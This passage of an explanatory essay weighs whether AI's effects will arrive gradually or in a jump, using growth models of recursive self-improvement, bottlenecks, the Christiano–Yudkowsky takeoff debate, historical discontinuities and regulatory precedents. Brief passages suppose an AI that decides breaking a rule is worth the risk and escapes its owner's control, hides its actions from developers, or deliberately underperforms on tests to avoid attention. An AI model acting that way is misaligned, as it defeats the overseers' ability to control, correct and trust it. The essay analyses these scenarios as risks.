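| *ε* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for endless doublings |
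|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 23 years | no limit |
| 0.9 | 13 months | 22 months | no limit |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | no limit |
| 1.1 | 11 months | 6 months | 15 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.4 years |

The last column shows why economists speak of an "explosion" in the bottom two rows. The doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a finite time, although growth would reach physical limits long before that. Just past the threshold, though, early growth looks much like growth just below it. The second doubling takes 13 months if *ε* is 0.9 and 11 months if it is 1.1, a difference researchers could easily miss in noisy data.

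Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how close AI research is to this threshold. In their model, *ε* has two parts. The first is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, which studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors put well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The second is an indirect effect, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

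So fully automating AI research would not guarantee acceleration. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a machine able to design better machines could still make slower and slower progress if good ideas ran out fast enough, whereas the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that such a machine would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark tests into one score. They rearrange the condition for acceleration so that the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

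- the return to research, meaning growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort, which they put at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year;
- the effect of efficiency on ability, which they put at about 6.5 points on the index for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency;
- the effect of ability on research, meaning the proportional rise in research productivity from one more point on the index.

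Research would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index made AI researchers more than about 15 percent (1/6.5) more productive, because the product would then exceed 1.

They estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, and the more recent Claude Opus 4.8. Early studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the top of the range in another survey of technical workers, the increase was about 4 percent per point.

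The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold, for small systems, to tenfold. With the tenfold estimate, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which is below their 9 percent. A smaller gain than the threefold one they use, or faster growth in research effort than they assume, would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models for its own staff had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that effort is growing faster than they assume. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that AI research is still below the threshold.

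The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and the effect of each extra point has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### What could stop or slow the acceleration?

Research could accelerate for a while and then stall. If training a system requires two equally costly processes and AI improves only one of them, even making that process free would only halve the total cost. Further progress would then depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt".

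The acceleration might also be confined to a few kinds of work. AI improves most easily at tasks where software can check the answer, such as coding and parts of mathematics. Skill at these tasks may be enough to speed up AI research but not to run a hospital or a building site, so AI research could pass its threshold while the wider economy changed little. Trammell and Korinek similarly find that automating production alone would greatly raise economic growth, but automating research alone might not.

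Adding more AI researchers has limits too. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, Trammell compared AI research to improving an assembly line. Hiring more engineers speeds up the work, but any number of them can make only so much progress in five minutes. He added that the comparison could be too pessimistic, because people divide large projects badly, whereas one very large AI might not have to divide them.

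Laws and local opposition can also slow the loop if it needs more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The time between one AI system and the next limits how fast the feedback can work. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) defines a reproduction number, *R*, similar to *k*. *R* is the boost an improvement gives to later research, multiplied by the share of that boost that survives into the next system, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Extra gains grow from one development cycle to the next if *R* is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

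If each cycle lasts *τ* years, an extra gain can grow at a rate of at most ln *R*/*τ* a year. With an *R* of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the gain would take at least ten months to double. With an *R* of 1.1, it would take at least 3.6 years. More researchers and chips can bring progress closer to this rate, but only a shorter cycle or a higher *R* can raise the maximum.

Burtsev finds that the growth rate passes smoothly through zero as *R* passes 1, so the crossing would be hard to see. Rapid progress doesn't prove that *R* is above 1, because heavy spending can speed up research without self-reinforcing feedback. *R* can fall below 1 again as the remaining ideas get harder to find.

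AI companies can pass the threshold together even if none could do so alone. Suppose each improvement at one of two companies leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at its rival, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. *R* is then 0.7 for each company alone but 1.1 for the two together. Someone measuring only one company could therefore miss the start of an acceleration across the industry.

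### Bottlenecks

A job with several necessary steps can't go faster than its slowest steps allow. Suppose the steps that take up a share *s* of the working time become instantaneous, and people spend all their time on the rest. Each unit of output now needs only 1 − *s* of the original time, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that becomes instantaneous | Output compared with before |
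|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | no limit from this work |

Most of the gains come late. If AI took over another tenth of the original work every year, output would reach twice its original level after five years, five times after eight, and ten times after nine. In the tenth year, the limit would disappear. Steady automation can therefore cause a very steep rise in output, although someone who knew what share of the work remained could predict it.

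The rise is even more sudden if AI has to take over several tasks together. Trammell gave Epoch AI the example of a colleague who has to explain an idea to him by email and then discuss it on a video call. An AI could write the email, but she would have to study its wording before the call, so writing it herself is quicker. The AI saves her no time until it can also handle the call, and then it saves her all the time she spent on both. He concludes that the gains from automation may come later and more suddenly than economists' models predict.

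### Work that the law reserves for people

The same formula shows when repealing a legal rule could cause a jump. Suppose preparing a contract takes ten hours. AI can do the first nine hours' work instantly, but the law requires a lawyer to do the last hour. Output can rise at most 10 times, however good the AI becomes. If AI could also do 54 minutes of the reserved hour, repealing the rule would leave six minutes of human work and raise the limit to 100 times.

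The size of the jump depends on how much of the work reserved for lawyers AI can already do when the rule ends. If AI could do none of it, repeal would change nothing. As in Yudkowsky's argument, the potential jump grows as AI improves while the rule stays fixed, but here people cause the jump by changing the law.

Licensing could hold output down even more than the formula suggests. The tenfold rise assumes that the staff whose work AI takes over can do the lawyer's hour instead. If a firm has one fully occupied lawyer and nine other staff, replacing those nine with AI produces no more contracts, although each contract costs less. Output would rise only as more people qualified as lawyers.

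An AI that ignored the rule might not produce useful contracts, because clients want documents that a court will accept. And once contracts were nearly free, something else would limit the business, such as the number of clients or the time courts take to settle disputes.

Economic models mostly leave out laws that reserve work for certain professions, such as lawyers and judges. *GATE* (2025), a detailed model of AI's effect on growth, does not cover these laws, though its developers list them among the bottlenecks they may add later.

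### Weak links in the whole economy

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the idea of bottlenecks to the whole economy, calling the slowest steps "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's main example. An ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computing became almost free, but the rest of people's work still took time.

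Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use American data to estimate how much past growth came from automation. They estimate about half, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). In their account, automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Over 50 years, a 3-point gap more than quadruples machines' productivity relative to people's. These figures are preliminary, and an earlier abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), gave at least 5 points on a slightly different measure.

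Their model for the future allows AI to automate research as well as production, so it includes the kind of feedback that Cunningham and colleagues study. But tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks that people still perform limit total output. Growth eventually accelerates, once few of those tasks remain. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that output in their model is only 4 percent higher by 2040, and that an explosion in growth is perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

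The timing depends heavily on how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, far above today's rate but below the 18.9 percent needed for output to double in four years. The blog's author expects growth of at least 30 percent by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

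Bottlenecks may not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. If the share of work that people still do halved every year, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the limit on output would double every year, from 10 times to 20 and then 40. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this research, describes a model of linked research fields in which growth can become unlimited despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough.

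Weak links delay AI's benefits but may not delay its harms, so a weak-link model that predicts slow growth doesn't imply that the harms will be slow too. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links could even bring some risks forward. Building something useful requires every step to work, but one failed step may be enough to destroy it. An AI that was superhuman only at software would add little to output, but somebody could use it to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

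### How threshold models differ from adoption models

The reaper spread gradually because farms had different adoption thresholds. Differences between AI agents that copy themselves would not make their spread gradual in the same way. Suppose 99 agents have a *k* of 0.9 and one has a *k* of 1.1, and every copy inherits its parent's *k*. The total falls from 100 to about 18 over the first 23 cycles as the common type dies out, so someone tracking only the total would see a long decline just before the growth began. The rare type then takes over, and the total passes 100 again in the 49th cycle.

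Bottlenecks are more like the farms, because industries have different slow steps and will remove them at different times. Sudden rises in single industries could therefore add up to a gradual rise in total output. A new model or a change in the law that removed the same bottleneck everywhere would be an exception.

An AI crosses the decision threshold when it judges that breaking a rule is worth the risk. Crossing it could start some of these processes but would not determine their speed. For example, an AI might escape its owner's control in an afternoon and then take years to multiply.

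| Model | What crosses the threshold | Do differences average out? | Likely warning | What sets the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction | Each event causes more than one other | No, the type that multiplies fastest takes over | Longer chains as *k* approaches 1, unless *k* leaps past it | Length of a cycle, and how far *k* is above 1 |
| AI improving AI | Help from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of research | Only partly, because companies learn from one another | Each gain in ability speeds up research more than the last | Time between one AI system and the next |
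| Bottleneck | AI becomes able, or legally allowed, to do the last necessary steps | Mostly, if industries have different bottlenecks | Queues and rising pay for the work that remains | How soon AI takes over that work |
| Spread by contact | Nothing, as the number of users simply grows | Yes | A slow rise in early use | How often non-users learn from users |
| Separate adoption thresholds | The technology becomes worthwhile for one more user | Yes, if users differ | Those who gain most adopt first | How fast costs fall |
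| Users who wait for one another | Enough people have joined to bring in the next | No, one person can decide the outcome | Very little, because a group about to move looks like a reluctant one | How quickly people respond to one another |

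## Why do others expect large effects before any such threshold?

Christiano accepts that AI might cross a threshold and improve very quickly afterwards, but he expects it to have transformed the economy before then. Yudkowsky's forecast of ordinary economic growth up to that point requires weaker systems to have small effects, either because people won't permit their use or because the systems aren't general enough to be worth much. Christiano thinks developers will make these weaker systems useful and investors will fund the work.

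### The weaker version comes first

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds AGI itself. The weaker version would still transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as with AGI.

Investors' interest in profit supports the argument. Suppose a company could raise $100 billion to train an AI able to take over the world. Christiano reasons that six months earlier, someone could have raised $50 billion to train an AI that would only transform the world, and made enormous profits for six months. Investors who expected this would fund the cheaper project first.

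Yudkowsky doubted that investors see so clearly. He said that financial markets have far more participants than the AI industry and are much easier to enter, yet prices still move late and sharply. His example, in September 2021, was the Chinese property company Evergrande, whose troubles he had read about weeks before the latest fall in share prices. Christiano pointed out that the overall stock market had dropped only 1.5 percent between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5 percent in the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the larger swings in shares closely linked to Evergrande.

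Investors in AI have not waited for a finished AGI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites an estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, and notes that this is faster than mobile phones spread in the 1980s.

Christiano expects jumps mainly in areas where few people have been trying. His example was Go, where he estimated how far ahead of the trend DeepMind was. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. DeepMind rated a successor to AlphaGo about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of about five, so the program was roughly 11 years early. After allowing for faster hardware and generous ratings, Christiano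 put the lead at about ten years. He attributed the jump to how little anyone had previously spent on Go.

He thinks such jumps become rarer as an innovation turns into an industry. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a sudden success, but planes had to become much better before they mattered economically, and by then many firms were improving them. He expects AI to resemble computers, cars, trains and solar panels. Nuclear weapons are the most abrupt comparison he considers plausible.

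### Does the argument cover permission?

Christiano also applies his reasoning to deployment delays. Today's AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI would be quick to deploy, so he expects AI of intermediate ability to fall somewhere in between.

This works well for delays caused by the difficulty of using AI, but less well for legal delays. A firm has to build checks around an unreliable system, but it could hand work to a better one with less preparation. A council that has banned driverless cars doesn't allow a few more of them each time the software improves slightly. Christiano's answer to the permission argument therefore depends more on Shulman's point that much of the economy is already open to AI.

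### Christiano's odds

Christiano argues against a fast takeoff, but in comments after the 2021 discussions he still put the chance of one, as defined by his doubling test, at about 30 percent. He gave 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines.

The other 70 percent includes outcomes besides slow takeoff. Christiano gave several other strange outcomes probabilities similar to the one he gave Yudkowsky's world. In one, growth never accelerates dramatically. In another, a single group takes control of the world and halts growth before output has doubled within a four-year period.

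Christiano first described the test as strict enough to exclude anything with a plausible historical precedent. He conceded that this was wrong after a commenter pointed to two apparent precedents that Kokotajlo had found in early agriculture, although Christiano expects better data to weaken both. He now compares a fast takeoff to the agricultural revolution sped up by a factor of ten thousand.

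Even the "slow" alternative would mean economic growth of about 19 percent a year, followed by a doubling in a single year. People would be making decisions about the most powerful systems while the world was already changing rapidly, whereas in Yudkowsky's scenario the world would still look much like the present.

Christiano has also said that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous because the effects come sooner only relative to the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He said that, measured from today, the "slow" curve starts to rise shortly before the "fast" one peaks, and it reaches its own peak later.

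Even Davidson, who models AI progress as continuous, is very unsure of the forecast of a three-year transition that Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he estimated about a 25 percent chance that AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs to all of them in less than a year, and about a 10 percent chance that this would take less than three months. He expects AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, which would shorten the transition. The effects could come later, because his estimates are about what AI could do.

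### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano thinks the best argument against his view is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two species have similar brains, but only humans build power stations. If the last AI before AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless, and AGI would arrive in a world that earlier AI had hardly changed.

Christiano answers that evolution didn't select for usefulness. Natural selection favours individuals that leave more descendants, and it responds only to immediate advantages. Chimpanzees that were slightly better at science would have gained nothing from it, even if science would have helped their species eventually. The human ability to outcompete other species was almost an accidental by-product of changes that helped individuals. AI developers work directly on making AI useful, so Christiano expects its usefulness to rise steadily. He thinks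 an AI in the chimpanzee's place in this comparison would have given its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else in 2018.

Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. A company that had cared about sales from the start would never have such a jump.

Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees are useless because they lack generality, whatever evolution was selecting for. To build a nuclear power station, a species has to master physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that its ancestors never needed. Early humans evolved to chip stone axes and outwit one another, but the same brains could also learn all of this. Evolution changes a species by a few genes at a time, so he concludes that a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain can make a huge range of abilities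 possible, and that AI developers could come across a similar change.

He concedes that the path may look different when people aim for generality. But he thinks Christiano's view depends on a very particular kind of AI, one general enough to double the world economy in four years but not general enough to build a much better AI. Regulators would have to let it spread, and no rival could find a more general design in the meantime. Unlike evolution, developers with a working design could also run it on a hundred times as many chips, or run some of its thoughts ten thousand times faster than a person's.

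Human evolution shows that ability can jump after a small change in design. But it is a single case, and we can't infer from it how much useful work AI will do before any such jump.

Language models provide a partial test. In 2021 Yudkowsky described GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before, as general in a shallow way: less deep than a chimpanzee, but able to handle a wide range of text. In 2025 Shah and colleagues described later models as having basic competence in coding, mathematics and interpreting images. Partly general systems have existed for years and attracted hundreds of millions of users, as Christiano's view predicts. But world economic growth is still about 3 percent a year, so these systems have not yet had the effects he expects from weaker AI.

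### Ten large jumps in the history of technology

Christiano says that history mostly supports his view, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. AI Impacts looked for other exceptions by searching for inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, then choosing measures for which it could find data. It also asked the public for suggestions. It ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, such as bridges, ships, explosives and chess programs.

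*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) measured jumps in trends by how many years of progress at the previous rate each one equaled. It found 88 jumps of more than ten years, including 39 of more than a hundred. Many of the trends were too short or irregular for a jump to mean much, so the researchers also judged whether each jump was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Only 14 of the 39 largest were, and those 14 came from ten events.

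| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 | After another century of taller pyramids, nobody built higher for nearly 4,000 years |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | About 400 | It ran at a loss for years |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | It failed after about a month |
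| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | It gave a lasting connection |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | It was about four times as fast as the best liners |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a span | Over 100 | It became the world's busiest road bridge |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per kilogram | About 7,000 | They were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives |
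| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by an object | 227 | It was accurate enough only for targets the size of a city |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | It cut the time from Moscow to New York from 14 hours to 24 minutes |
| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 | Faster discoveries followed |

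All ten jumps are in technical measures of an object's size, speed, range or physical properties, and none is in deaths, output or any other measure of social effects. Some of the inventions did change society, but the study doesn't show that they changed it suddenly. It also examined few broad social measures in which such a jump could have appeared.

Even a huge technical jump can be limited to a narrow use. AI Impacts measured the speed of transatlantic communication by the time needed to send 140 characters. The first telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump also depends on the curve fitted to earlier ships, and falls from 400 years of progress to about 12 if ship sizes were following a hyperbola.

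Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are desirable traits that are not a product's main purpose, such as a ship's size. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had a jump of more than a hundred years. This fits Christiano's claim that progress is smoother on what people are trying hardest to improve.

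This argument is less reassuring about the ability that matters most to Yudkowsky, an AI's ability to hide its actions from its developers. Developers are trying to make AI useful, but they aren't trying to make it better at hiding things from them. That ability would be a by-product, as the ability to do science was for early humans, so it could jump even if usefulness rose steadily.

### How steady progress produced a jump in speed

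The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic resulted from gradual progress. The Wright brothers' plane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, a speed the fastest liners averaged by 1909. Grace calculates that if the plane could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But early planes could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. By the time planes had that range, they had also become much faster, so the record for crossing speed reflected 16 years of improvement all at once.

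Missiles followed the same pattern because an unpowered missile has to leave at roughly 7,000 knots to travel as far as the shortest Atlantic crossing. The first one to cross therefore had to be far faster than any plane. Someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump.

The need for permission could keep improvements in AI out of the record until a system gets past that barrier, as limited range did for planes. These cases therefore support the form of Yudkowsky's argument. They also suggest that people can foresee such a jump if they track the ability itself instead of its effects, at least when nobody is hiding the ability.

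### What selection does to the rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large and clear jump. The share for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers looked for trends that might have jumped. AI Impacts treats 32 percent as a loose upper limit.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere surveyed technologies without selecting them for their likelihood of a jump, and arrived at 24 percent. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's lead author, argued that the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5 percent. He saw no equivalent in AI to the newly discovered physics behind nuclear weapons, and AI researchers had already had 60 years to find the easy improvements. He also argued that a jump near human-level ability is less likely than a jump somewhere along the curve, because it is a more specific outcome.

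Across the 38 trends, large and clear jumps came at an average rate of about one per trend every thousand years. At that rate, a particular trend has about a 3 percent chance of such a jump within 30 years. If the trends were independent, the chance of a jump in at least one of the 38 over the same period would be about 68 percent. A jump in some trend is therefore much more likely than a jump in a specific one, such as world output.

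Grace also found that the rate of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that a jump can be the start of a period of faster progress.

### DeepMind's assumption of continuity

Shah and colleagues base part of DeepMind's safety plans on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI ability rises fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. If this holds, developers can test safety methods on today's systems and prepare for the next few steps. The plans can tolerate some surprises, as long as they are rare, confined to narrow skills, and not so large that a model goes from failing at a task to doing it reliably in one step.

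Their evidence comes mostly from tests of language models. One study they cite predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Single tasks are less predictable, but the paper found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent correct in one step, and two of those involved about a tenfold increase in computing power.

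Some apparent jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer needs ten correct steps and a model has the same chance of getting each step right.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A test that gives credit for each step would show a modest improvement, while one that counts only complete answers would show a leap. Shah and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from this, because people usually care about the complete answer, and researchers tend to find the smoother measure only after a jump has surprised them.

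People who expect large effects before any such threshold still consider threshold effects the most compelling argument for future jumps, because an AI's reasoning might become coherent enough to unlock many new abilities at once. They give a smaller example from existing models, where asking a model to write out its reasoning improves its answers only once the model is large enough. But that threshold is the size at which this method overtakes direct answers, and average performance with the method rises smoothly as models grow. They expect crossing a threshold to have minimal impact, since many technologies have thresholds and large jumps are still rare.

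That inference relies on the same history as Christiano's argument. The paper cites Grace for the claim that jumps are rare, and both Grace and Christiano for the claim that the arguments that AI will be different are weak, so it doesn't independently support Grace's or Christiano's views.

Approximate continuity also does not limit how fast AI improves in calendar time. If AI took over AI research, research effort could rise enormously within a short time, and ability would rise with it. Shah and colleagues see a significant chance that this would look like a large jump in time, even though ability stayed in line with effort. They also describe how a sudden change could occur if someone outside the company discovered a technique that made models already in public use much more capable.

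The paper's assumption about AI's ability leaves open how that ability turns into social and economic effects. The permission argument applies to this second step, so someone could accept everything the paper says about continuity and still expect a jump when AI gets past a legal barrier.

### Base rates and systems that act by themselves

Past technologies are a reasonable guide to how suddenly AI's useful abilities will improve, because engineers develop AI much as they developed planes, through many small changes and a few large ones. They are a poorer guide to what happens if an AI acts without permission, because the effects of the Paris Gun and the telegraph depended on how people chose to use them. No technology in AI Impacts' study could pursue its own aims or deliberately do worse on a test to avoid attention.

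Rob Bensinger, who took part in the same conversations as Yudkowsky and Christiano, argued that anyone estimating the power of the first atomic bomb should have studied nuclear physics, not the record of the first steam engine or telescope. He is right that a well-understood mechanism should count for more than a base rate. But physicists in the 1940s could calculate how much energy a chain reaction would release, and nobody can yet make a similar calculation for an AI that escapes human control. Until someone can, the historical rate is a sensible starting point for estimating AI's abilities, adjusted for how AI differs from earlier technologies.

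Historical base rates count against Christiano's view as well as Yudkowsky's. World output has never doubled in four years, so someone relying on history alone would expect neither a slow takeoff nor a fast one. They would agree with the economists who expect AI's effects to take decades.

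## Could effects jump without an AI breaking any rule?

AI's effects could jump even if every AI system does only what its operators want. This could happen if a government lifts a rule quickly, if people use a technology before the law allows it, or if an employer replaces staff with AI where no rule forbids it. Yudkowsky's permission argument relies instead on an AI that acts without approval.

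### Emergency approval

Covid-19 vaccines are the best-documented recent case of governments removing a delay. Developing a vaccine takes ten years on average, and had never taken less than four before Covid-19, according to *The quest for more effective vaccine markets*. Scientists shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 12 January 2020. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine received an American emergency use authorisation 334 days later, on 11 December, according to *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* (King, 2024). This authorisation lets doctors use a product before the Food and Drug Administration has fully approved it. King lists four Chinese vaccines that had some form of authorisation by 22 July.

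Moderna's vaccine closely resembles Yudkowsky's example of a vaccine designed in a day. Scientists settled its design on 13 January 2020, within two days of receiving the sequence, and the first volunteer was injected 63 days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. American regulators authorised it on 18 December. Design therefore took less than 1 percent of the total time, which supports Yudkowsky's view that faster design alone would change little. But the rest of the process shrank from years to eleven months, which did not require an AI to evade a regulator.

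Regulators kept the trials but let companies carry out more steps at the same time. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a US Government Accountability Office report on the federal vaccine programme, found that development followed traditional practices with some adaptations. For example, some trial phases overlapped with one another and with animal studies. Companies also started large-scale production before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

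This approach was expensive because a failed trial could make a factory's entire output worthless. Governments took on much of that risk. GAO reported that by 15 October 2020 the American programme had announced more than $10 billion for six vaccine candidates.

Permission and money explain only part of the speed. Researchers had worked on messenger RNA vaccines for two decades and had already studied related viruses. The disease was also common enough for trials to give quick results.

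King cites estimates that five of the vaccines prevented about 17 million deaths in the first year of vaccination. Another 27 had been authorised somewhere by the end of 2021 but made little difference to the pandemic worldwide, mainly because their makers could not produce enough doses in time.

Once regulators were willing to move quickly, factories became the main limit on Covid vaccines. Novavax sold its only factory in 2019. It announced in June 2021 that its vaccine was 90 percent effective, but the United States did not authorise it until July 2022, reportedly because of manufacturing problems. At a Maryland plant that made Janssen's vaccine, contamination led to the loss of 75 million doses.

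Software doesn't have to be made in a factory as vaccines do, although it needs computing power. If a regulator allowed an existing AI system to diagnose patients, hospitals could have access to it the same day. Lifting a rule on software could therefore have faster effects than lifting one on vaccines, if hospitals were ready to use it.

Covid-19 also gave governments an obvious reason to act. Clancy's objection was that voters may see no reason to relax rules on AI while those rules keep its benefits small. A pandemic, a war or a rival country's sudden lead could give voters a reason before the benefits are visible.

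### Military use and special zones

Governments often exempt their armed forces from rules that bind everyone else. The European Union's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Armed forces have procurement and safety rules of their own, but a defence minister can change these without new legislation. In July 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled policies that had restricted purchases of small drones and gave lower-ranking commanders authority to buy them.

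Military effects could therefore jump while civilian rules stayed the same. A country that gave AI more control over its weapons might gain a large advantage within months, with little change in economic output. Its armed forces would still have to buy equipment and train people to use it, so changing the rules would have the fastest effect where suitable equipment was already in service.

Special economic zones relax rules for one place rather than for one user. China made Shenzhen a special economic zone in 1980 and allowed foreign investment and private business there that it restricted elsewhere. By official figures, the city's output then grew by an average of about 20 percent a year for four decades, slightly faster than the 18.9 percent a year needed to double output in four years. But workers and money moved to Shenzhen from elsewhere, so the city's growth overstates how much the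 same policy would have raised growth across the whole country.

Shenzhen later used its law-making powers to allow driverless cars on designated roads from August 2022. Some American states have set up narrower exemptions for AI. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 lets approved companies test AI systems for up to three years without some of the state licences they would otherwise need. That month, Utah announced that it would let an AI system made by Doctronic renew some routine prescriptions.

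Programmes like these are meant to be small, which makes a sudden change less likely at first because officials can watch for mistakes and expand the programmes slowly. A jump would be more likely if a trial went so well that many other states copied it within a few months, as in Granovetter's model, where people wait until enough others have acted.

### Use before the law allows it

Napster, a program that let people copy music from one another's computers, appeared in June 1999 and gained tens of millions of users in less than two years, even though much of the copying infringed copyright. Record companies sued, and Napster closed its service in July 2001 after a court ordered it to block infringing songs. Many users moved to file-sharing networks such as Kazaa, which were harder to shut down because they had no central list of songs.

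American recorded-music revenue had been growing, but it fell from about $14.6 billion in 1999 to roughly half that a decade later, an average fall of only about 6 or 7 percent a year. Use of file-sharing rose far more abruptly than its measured effect on the industry. Economists disagree about how much of the fall file-sharing caused, because legal downloads also let people buy one song instead of a whole album.

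Between 2003 and 2008 the record industry took legal action against about 35,000 people, but file sharing continued. The industry also licensed its music to legal services, first on a large scale with Apple's iTunes Store in 2003. The industry's American revenue did not return to sustained growth until about 2016, when paid streaming had become popular.

Ride-hailing companies needed cars and drivers, so they spread city by city. Uber, then called UberCab, began carrying passengers in San Francisco in 2010. That October, state and city regulators ordered it to stop because it had no taxi licence. The company removed "Cab" from its name and kept operating. In September 2013, after Uber had spent three years winning customers and political support, California created a new legal category for ride-hailing firms.

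Ride-hailing caused a jump by some measures but not by others. The number of rides rose steeply but continuously as drivers and passengers joined. The price of a New York taxi medallion, the permit to operate a yellow cab, had risen for years and passed $1 million by 2014, but in 2018 some medallions sold for less than $200,000. A medallion's price reflects the income buyers expect it to earn, so it can collapse long before taxis lose most of their passengers. In August 2018 the city stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars.

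AI software is easier to copy than a taxi fleet, so unlawful use of AI would probably spread more like file-sharing. A chatbot that gives legal or medical advice could reach millions of people before a regulator decided whether it needed a licence. But people would start using it at different times and rely on it to different degrees, so its effects would grow steeply rather than appear all at once.

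In both cases, companies and their customers decided to ignore the rules. They could be fined, sued or offered a legal alternative, and eventually they were.

### An AI that takes over a whole job

Replacing an employee with software usually requires no approval. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that this could begin suddenly. He describes a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that would join a company much like a new employee. It would learn about the company, message colleagues, use ordinary office software and complete projects that take a person weeks.

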